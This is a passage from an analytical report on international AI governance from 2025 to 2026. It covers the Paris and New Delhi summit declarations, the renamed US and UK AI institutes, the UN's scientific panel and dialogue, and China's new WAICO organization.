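The American government didn't immediately explain its refusal, Reuters noted. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes an official from a signatory state who was present for the talks as saying that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Worldcrunch argued that the real problem was the statement's worldview, in which case redrafting a few phrases would not have helped. But a year later the same administration endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, so it did not object to every joint text.

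Tom Wells, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said Britain agreed with much of the statement but declined to sign because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). He added, "This is not about the U.S."

The text supports the British complaint. The drafters had dropped the security dangers that Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley. The language on governance also became vaguer at the last minute. In the 7 February version of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments say they have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the published version they only take note of discussions in other forums.

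Other British explanations fit less well. A person close to the government told reporters that the wording was "too restrictive", although the text was non-binding and Britain also found it too vague. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites a government source who was concerned about language that Britain could not amend. Late changes would certainly have been difficult. The European Commission had submitted the final text to EU governments on 4 February, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February.

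Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the ethicist John Tasioulas saw strategic alignment with the United States as one of the causes. The timing supports him, but Japan, Australia and Canada also depend on American goodwill, and they endorsed the statement. Britain also had its own tradition to draw on, an approach to AI that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. Britain's stated reasons were probably sincere, and the American refusal probably made it easier to act on them.

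### Vice-President Vance's argument

Vice-President JD Vance spoke on the second day and left before the closing address. He did not mention the statement in his speech, which Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) reproduces in full. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and made three arguments relevant to whether forums like this one are neutral.

He began by arguing that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if regulation did not deter people from taking risks. Small companies often cannot afford to comply with complicated rules as large ones can, so regulation tends to protect the companies that are already ahead. His main example was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said had led some small firms to block European users. He concluded that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the public or the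 company would benefit.

Vance's criticism mostly doesn't apply to the Paris statement. The signatories proposed no rules for companies. They promised to make innovation "thrive" and wanted to avoid market concentration, which also concerned Vance. He attacked EU laws that would have applied whatever happened at the summit. He had somewhat better grounds for worrying about where international coordination might lead, since Macron called for global AI rules. But Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, also promised to cut red tape, and Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) noted that Europe seemed to be having second thoughts about strict regulation.

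The point about dominant companies applies better to Bletchley, where British critics had made the same complaint from the left. The complaint is a good reason to examine who wrote a proposed rule, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary, because a company can profit from a rule against a real danger.

Vance's second argument was that governments, businesses and non-profits had used AI to promote unpopular social agendas. He cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He also objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which he said made companies police "so-called misinformation". He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict free speech.

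Those images came from companies' decisions about their own products, not from any safety forum. But the Paris text does give Vance some support. Gender equality and diversity are values, and his administration was removing programmes that promoted them at home. The phrase "information integrity" is also uncomfortable in a text that China signed, because a government that censors its critics can easily claim to be protecting the public from false information.

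One reply is that the values in the text are not specific to one bloc. Hungary, the United Arab Emirates, the Vatican and China all accepted them, at least on paper. This answers the charge that the statement expressed only Western liberal opinion, though wide acceptance does not make the text value-neutral. Another reply is that Vance did not offer a neutral alternative. He wanted American technology to remain "the gold standard, worldwide" and hoped to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised the speech, called its vision "pro-U.S." as well as friendly to innovation.

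Finally, Vance warned against dealing with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He compared cheap AI to the subsidised cameras and 5G equipment they had exported. A country that partnered with them, he said, was "chaining" itself to a master that wanted to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its model weeks before.

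Vance's argument was about whose technology to buy. He did not say that France should have kept China out, and a government can discuss the risks of AI with China without installing a Chinese model in its ministries. His argument is relevant to the statement mainly because the statement supports open models, and that support helps DeepSeek find users abroad. The Trump administration later decided that it could discuss AI safety with Beijing directly.

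Vance added near the end that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Shivaram (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, wrote more bluntly that, in the administration's view, the less attention safety and regulation get, the better for America's lead.

### A showcase for French and European industry

Critics on the other side could say that France had turned a safety forum into a trade fair. CSIS reports that the French government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, and that Macron used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI. He promoted French nuclear power to run data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Von der Leyen announced a plan to bring European investment in AI to €200 billion, of which €20 billion would go to very large computing centres. The Associated Press article *JD Vance rails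 against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* reports that the organisers wanted the summit to increase investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China.

Some of the statement's wording suits these aims. eTrade for all points out that France celebrated Mistral, its leading developer of open models, at the summit. The signatories made open models part of their approach. Language against market concentration helps any country whose companies are trying to catch up. The summit's discussion of energy also gave France a chance to promote its plentiful nuclear power.

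However, these passages would help many countries besides France, since Indian and Brazilian companies and American start-ups could also use open models. The investment announcements were separate from the statement, so a government could endorse the text without promising France anything. Britain, too, had used Bletchley to raise its standing. The more serious question is whether France dropped subjects because they would have been awkward for its industry. Thresholds for severe risk disappeared, and they might have been awkward for Mistral because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. No evidence has emerged that this was the reason.

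### The missing risks

Safety researchers focused more on what had been dropped than on France's motives. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to endorse the statement because it was vague and lacked ambition. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to concentrate on the risks of AI, its economic effects and "the need for democracies to keep the lead", a list that combines concern about safety with a wish for one side to win.

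The agenda and the text support the researchers' complaint. Trust was one of five topics, and the signatories took no further step on severe risks. Discussion of those risks moved to the side events, where CSIS found a lively debate about loss of human control. By then, many companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the summit, choosing instead to show new products.

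Tasioulas welcomed the move away from what he called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, and thought the statement reflected common concerns about work, human rights and sustainability. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presented the text as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul. A summit can reasonably discuss jobs, which matter to far more people than model evaluations do. But the French choice had a drawback, because several UN bodies and the OECD already dealt with AI's social effects, while the summits were the main place where governments discussed the dangers of frontier models with the companies that built them.

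Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", but the summit had already shifted its focus away from safety. CSIS thinks his government clearly agreed with Macron about playing down risk and emphasising opportunity. They disagreed mostly about European law and the value of multilateral bodies.

### The two institutes change their names

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

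Much of this was a change of name. The institute kept its initials and staff, and it had tested from the beginning whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The work on crime was new, and so was the exclusion of bias, although bias had never been the institute's main focus. The new name matched Britain's stated reason for refusing the Paris text, but it would also have pleased Washington, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

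The American change went further. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed within the government's standards agency and would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems, including those of adversaries, and to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

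The American centre's job of defending American companies abroad affects its role in the institute network. One of its partners there, the EU's AI Office, enforces the kind of law that the centre is supposed to oppose. Scientists from the two bodies can still compare test results, but the centre is harder to describe as purely technical.

### Whether "safety" became a partisan word

In the United States, the move away from the word "safety" largely followed a change of government. The Biden administration had founded a safety institute and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while the Trump administration removed the word and mocked concerns about safety. In Britain, by contrast, a Labour government renamed the institute its Conservative predecessor had founded but kept most of its work. France had moved away from the word before President Trump took office in January 2025, and the European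 Commission was already preparing for an "AI Action Summit" in November 2024. American politics therefore can't be the whole explanation, since governments that wanted investment had their own reasons to stop talking about danger.

"Safety" could also mean either stopping a model from helping a terrorist or stopping it from insulting a minority, and people who wanted the first did not always want the second. The new names separate the two. The British and American governments kept the tests for dangerous abilities but dropped the focus on bias. This is some evidence that governments with very different politics can want the same tests, as long as nobody attaches a disputed social programme to them.

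"Security" is also a biased term, though, because it usually means the security of one state against others. That makes it a poor heading under which to invite a rival. A British official can more easily explain why China is needed in a discussion of safety than in one of national security. Loss of control over AI also fits badly under the new heading, because no enemy causes it, and it is one of the few dangers that threaten the United States and China in much the same way.

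A host that wanted a neutral agenda could include every subject that some government cares about, which is roughly what France did. The resulting text had something for almost everyone but little on any subject, and two important governments still refused it. A host could instead keep to dangers that every government wants to avoid, whatever its politics. That agenda would be easier to defend against Vance's charge of ideology, but countries that care more about jobs or access to computing power would have good reason to feel left out. They might accept it more readily if they had another forum for those subjects, and if the host explained its choice of risks using evidence that their own scientists had reviewed. France could have used Bengio's report this way in Paris.

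## New Delhi 2026: wide endorsement and a thin text

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country. The United States and Britain, which had refused the Paris text, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia and more than eighty other states. The declaration had more endorsements than any earlier one in the series and less content about the dangers of advanced AI.

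### India's agenda

India organised the summit around three themes, or sutras (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, or chakras. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the groups covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, social good and "democratizing AI resources", which means making AI and its infrastructure affordable to more countries. Only the trusted AI group had much to do with safety. CPPR's *India AI Summit* calls this an intentional shift away from risk and towards questions that mattered for India's development.

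Many of the guests wanted the same shift. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, thought no credible Western summit would have used the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and she liked that it made welfare a respectable subject. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, quotes both her and delegates who suspected the Indian government of posturing.

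India also opened the summit to more people. Bletchley had been a small, closed meeting, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance in New Delhi at 300,000. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said this was a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Far fewer people took part in the drafting. The working groups prepared the outcomes in advance, and India, Singapore and Canada chaired the one on science, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

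The declaration covers safety in a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. The think tank IAPS points out in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that the declaration does not mention frontier AI. The text also omits the words "safety" and "risk", and the severe dangers that governments had listed at Bletchley.

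AI companies made weaker promises in New Delhi than they had in Seoul. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. The language promise is relevant to safety because the institute network had found that safeguards vary in strength from one language to another. But neither promise requires a company to decide what it would do with a model that proved dangerous. IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat, though it adds that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

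Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Bengio presented the second edition of his report in New Delhi, and side events covered testing. The official technical products were the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, and a network of institutions that use AI for scientific research. Neither commits anyone to testing advanced models together.

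### Who endorsed, and when

News reports give totals between 86 and 92, and most were correct when published. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports the exact figure for 21 February as 86 states and two international organizations, which Indian officials counted as 88. The organizations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions.

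| Date in 2026 | States | Organizations | Total | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | – |
| 23 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Later | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The total of 89 comes from MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade also lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not those that joined later. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the next total, 91. Colombia appears only on the longest list, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the final text. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) has 81 in its headline but 88 in the article, so the 81 is probably a mistake.

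Russia was among the first endorsers, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In New Delhi, governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and "national laws", which fit Russia's earlier position at UNESCO and probably made the text easy to accept. Ukraine, Iran, Israel and all ten founding members of the institute network also endorsed the declaration.

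Pakistan, Turkey, South Africa and Nigeria are missing from the list of endorsers, although Nigeria had endorsed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul. They may have refused, or had nobody there with the authority to agree.

### A day's delay and an unchanged text

India had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but waited until Saturday to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). On Friday, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was still citing at least 70 signatories, so the delay may well have added some.

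The extra day did not change the content. EU governments had received a revised draft by 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is almost word for word the text that India published eleven days later. The draft had a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of their names. The published version omits the blank, changes "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and corrects "will work to fostering". The other changes are to spelling and punctuation.

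The draft of 10 February was already a revision, so governments may have removed stronger language before then. But they had settled the text more than a week before the leaders met, and India spent the remaining time seeking more endorsers.

### Why the United States endorsed

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios (2026) also argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local" and accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. He warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". By 21 February, the United States had endorsed the summit's declaration, which critics described in similar terms.

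Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. This is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was also non-binding. The New Delhi wording was much easier for the Trump administration to accept. The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "governance". It omits the language about multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris. The only environmental language left is support for energy-efficient AI and a reference to AI's demands on natural resources.

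The American delegation also came to promote exports. Kratsios announced new programmes to help other countries buy and run American chips and models, with loans from several US agencies and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. The delegation was due to include the Commerce Department's under-secretary for international trade, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*. That week India and the United States issued their own declaration, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing chip supply chains against Chinese competition. These agreements would have made it awkward for the United States to refuse India's summit declaration in the same week.

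India wanted the phrase "national sovereignty" in the declaration, and it suited the United States as well. IAPS explains that governments in New Delhi used "sovereignty" to mean different things. India meant building its own AI, France meant independence from a few powerful foreign companies, and Kratsios meant a country running American technology under its own control. He considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. The declaration does not define sovereignty, so the governments did not have to agree on a meaning.

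### China's small delegation

China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi than to Paris, and it made fewer speeches and announcements. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February, and officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also came. These details are from I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, which credits the Chinese science ministry. Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from the summit, and Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* wrongly claims that it sent no delegation.

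The simplest explanation is that the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who noted that it was also the start of Ramadan. India had formally invited China in December, and scheduling a global meeting over two major holidays looks careless rather than hostile to China. But the holiday doesn't explain why Chen mostly repeated old positions, or why he promoted the next AI conference in Shanghai without mentioning China's plan for WAICO.

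Rivalry with India is the other common explanation for China's limited presence. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) contrasts that presence with the more visible American and allied delegations and interprets it as a sign of growing competition. India's decision to join Pax Silica fits this interpretation. But relations between China and India had been improving since Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Xi Jinping in August 2025, and Lokmat Times mentions the return of direct flights and tourist visas. An Indian diplomat in Shanghai presented China's participation in the summit as evidence of this improvement. The Chinese commentators surveyed in ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026) did not regard India as a peer competitor and saw the summit mainly as a bid for visibility. Beijing may have felt little need either to boycott the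 event or to add to its prestige.

The rank of China's delegation is weak evidence of a snub, since it had also sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. The United States didn't send its head of state to New Delhi either.

China could endorse the text without sending a large delegation because most of the work on it took place before the summit. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua scholar, represented China in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He took part in several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the final documents. The text also suited Beijing because it supports open-source AI and wider access for developing countries and, unlike the Paris statement, does not mention human rights.

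### A trade fair and a set of generic promises

Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani alone pledged $210 billion, but Reliance's pledge covers seven years and Adani's runs until 2035, so their total is not directly comparable with his two-year figure. France had also used its summit to promote investment.

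Before the event, in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) described every summit in the series as a struggle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry, with safety getting less attention over time. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, thought the summit confirmed this view. She called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said that the American endorsement in particular showed that the industry approved of the agenda.

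The text supports her use of the word "generic". The governments "take note" of a charter, platform or set of principles six times. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a document without committing themselves to it. The governments address job losses through retraining and AI's electricity demand by stressing efficiency, but set no targets for either. Stuart Russell, who wants binding rules, was less critical, telling the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries could build on them.

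India's government replied that the declaration's achievement was its wide support. Its official release described a "broad-based global consensus", and its magazine New India Samachar (2026) called the declaration a milestone in global cooperation. "Global" is an overstatement, since ninety states are fewer than half of the UN's members. But twelve African states endorsed the text, compared with three at Bletchley, as did thirteen from Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with two. Many of these governments had taken no part in the earlier meetings, and it is much harder to complain of New Delhi that rich countries were deciding for everyone else.

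The consensus has little value for safety, however, because the governments left out nearly everything they might have disagreed about. India's best diplomatic result was getting the United States and China to endorse the same text again. In 2023 both had endorsed a text that warned of catastrophic harm, so the New Delhi text was a step back, even if it was the most anyone could have got from the Trump administration.

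### A coalition of middle powers

Some delegates were more interested in what the "middle powers" could do together. These are states such as Canada, France and India, which have large economies or diplomatic weight but are far behind the United States and China in AI. President Trump's threats to take Greenland had made American allies nervous about depending on American technology. Tech Policy Press' *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* discusses a January speech at Davos in which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that economic integration could become "the source of your subordination". After the summit, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a coalition forming a third pole in AI now seemed "just about possible", according to Newswav's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?*.

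The most ambitious plan is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together. Brakel proposes it in Singh (2026), *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, as a way for middle powers to pool the large amounts of money and data they would need. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Open Future points out in *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) that the middle powers do not control the supply of chips. A joint laboratory would therefore depend on at least one of the powers it was meant to balance, probably for years.

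Bargaining together would cost less than building together, but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts it would work. He told Perrigo that development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces either to listen to anyone else. This seems too pessimistic, because by Kratsios's own figures more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and the companies would not want to lose them. But to use that leverage, governments would have to agree on common conditions, such as outside testing before release, and be ready to do without the best models if a company refused. Each would be tempted to make its own deal first, and the new American export programmes offer such deals.

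India's own position shows the difficulty. It courted France and Brazil during the summit but also joined Pax Silica, which already included Japan, South Korea and Britain, all plausible coalition members. The Tribune's *India's AI ambition faces structural limits* concludes that closer alignment with Washington may improve India's access to technology but makes it harder for India to stay neutral.

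Joint safety testing would be the easiest place to begin, because most members of the institute network are middle powers and they have already practised it. They could test open models without permission. They would need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased American models, and the British institute has since learned that Washington can stop that cooperation.

The New Delhi summit did not produce a coalition, though Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* argues that India could have led one. The closest result was the research network that India had prepared with Singapore and Canada. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) had predicted that smaller and regional gatherings would be more likely to find solutions, and a dozen governments willing to set common conditions for AI companies would probably have needed a smaller meeting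 than the one India hosted.

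## Forums open to every state: the UN dialogue and the organization in Shanghai

India persuaded ninety states to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, but it was still a host asking invited states to accept a text. In July 2026 the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every state, and China founded WAICO in Shanghai and invited every state to join. Both were responding to the complaint that a few rich countries had been making the rules for AI without the rest of the world.

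### The 118 absent countries

The usual evidence for the complaint is that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven AI governance initiatives. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts set up in October 2023, made this count in 2024. Its members spoke for themselves rather than for their governments or employers. Its final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), was published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*.

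The experts looked only at initiatives outside the UN that reached beyond a single region. They chose seven: the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. They then counted how many each UN member had joined and found that seven countries had joined them all.

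Those seven could only be the members of the G7, because no other country can join a G7 statement. The larger number, that of absent countries, also depends on which initiatives the experts chose. If they had included UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, almost no country would have counted as absent.

The figure of 118 still fairly reflects an important gap in participation. Most African governments had no part in any of the seven texts, although their citizens use the same models as everyone else. But the count covers only those seven texts and is two years old. A new count would be lower because twelve African states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

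### What the UN created

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that established the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, Russian edition).

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, then draws up a list that takes into account expertise, regional balance and gender balance. The Assembly appoints the people on the list. Governments can nominate candidates, whom the Secretary-General must consider, but he may not choose more than two people with the same nationality or employer. The United States and China can therefore have at most two members each, like every other country.

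Governments chose the advisers to Bengio's report more directly than they chose the UN's experts, but the advisers only comment on a draft, while the experts are responsible for their own report.

The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but doesn't test models. Once a year it publishes a summary for governments that has to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the experts can report that a danger is growing but can't tell a state what to do about it.

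Governments discuss that summary at the Dialogue. They meet once a year alongside an existing UN conference, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. Companies, academics and campaigners can also contribute. The Assembly listed the main subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, the gap in capacity between countries, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run each session and summarize it.

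If the Panel found that models' safeguards fail more often in Swahili than in English, its experts would describe the evidence in their report and present it at the Dialogue. Delegates from Kenya and Tanzania might ask for better testing, and the co-chairs would record the request. To get further, a government would have to propose a nonbinding resolution in the General Assembly or raise the matter with the companies.

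The Geneva session in July 2026 therefore had the Panel's first scientific report to discuss but no declaration for states to endorse or refuse. The New York session may matter more, because its co-chairs are supposed to look for priorities that governments can agree on. That would still produce only a list of priorities, as a contribution to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

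### The vote and the American objections

The Assembly appointed the first 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 states did not vote. The American delegate said that the UN was exceeding its mandate and that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments could influence.

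Kratsios was blunter in New Delhi the following week, as was President Trump before the Assembly in September.

These objections are hard to reconcile with the limits on the two bodies, since the Panel is not allowed to make recommendations and the Dialogue cannot make decisions. The American argument would be stronger if it were about the long run, because scientific reviews influence what governments later regard as a problem, and a list of priorities could become the outline of a treaty. The twenty countries that asked in September 2026 for an institution with powers of verification showed that some governments want more than a yearly conversation. But the United States could oppose such an institution when somebody proposes one, and in the meantime it has given up the chance to influence the discussion.

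### Whether universal membership makes a forum neutral

No host can exclude a state from the Dialogue, so there is no argument over invitations. The United States and China both belong automatically, as does Paraguay, which has diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but does not belong, because it has no seat at the UN.

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of its population or how many AI laboratories it has. The Group of 77, an alliance of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China, can pass a resolution without any Western votes. This gives governments that fear Chinese influence some reason to worry.

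The vote on the Panel is poor evidence for the worry, though, because American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on help for poorer countries, both without a vote, and the two countries co-sponsored each other's text. Since then the dispute has mainly been about whether the UN should deal with AI governance at all, and few governments have shared the Trump administration's position on that.

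The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. This probably made agreement possible, since states with advanced weapons rarely want to discuss them in front of everyone, and other meetings deal with military AI. But the limit suits those states better than it suits their possible targets. At a WAICO meeting in Beijing in November 2026, an Iranian official said that the American and Israeli use of AI in war had led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran's claim needs independent confirmation, but it shows why a government might regard a discussion of AI risk that leaves out weapons as one-sided.

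People who have trained or tested the most capable models mostly live in a few countries and work for a handful of companies and institutes, so a panel with regional balance and a limit of two members per country can include only a few of them. In exchange, it gains people who know how AI affects a hospital in Senegal or a call centre in the Philippines. That is a sensible choice for a body meant to inform every government, but it makes the Panel less suited to questions such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

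### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and objected to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures that hold other countries back. China also supported testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. It wanted governments to use the UN to discuss setting up an international body to govern AI.

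In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for its own international AI body, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials stressed that the UN would remain the "main channel" for AI governance and that the new organization would be a "useful supplement". In its account of the preparations, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions Xi's participation in the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in autumn 2025 and the Chinese government's June 2026 white paper on global governance.

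For a year, no country publicly announced that it would join the organization, but 29 signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the eve of China's yearly AI conference. In *China Plants The Flag*, aicentral takes this as a sign of a good deal of private diplomacy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

China was therefore both proposer and host, and the treaty also made it the depositary, the state that other members notify when they accept the agreement. The standing committee of China's parliament approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization was still under preparation, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

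Russia followed with a government decree, which Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but that date may apply only to the Russian decree. Tehran Times calls the Beijing meeting WAICO's "first summit", but it may have been closer to a preparatory conference, since few ratifications had been announced by then.

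### The rules of the organization

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN, although its founders promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it aims to promote cooperation on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Any sovereign state can join, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

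According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also create working groups and admit any outside state or intergovernmental organization as an observer. SESEC likens WAICO to a version of the Global Partnership on AI designed with developing countries in mind.

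China's foreign ministry announced the signing without explaining how the Council votes or who pays for the Secretariat. These points matter more than the principles. If the Council decides by simple majority, the other members can outvote China. If it needs consensus, China can block any decision, but so can a small member such as Lesotho. If China covers most of the budget, it will have influence over the staff and the programme whatever the voting rule.

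The organization's planned work is partly technical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru also lists joint research and education projects, help coordinating national AI strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

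### Who joined and who stayed away

The most complete list of the founders is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from Supercar Blondie, a website best known for cars. Its totals for Africa and Asia match aicentral's. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more states that signed two weeks later.

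| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
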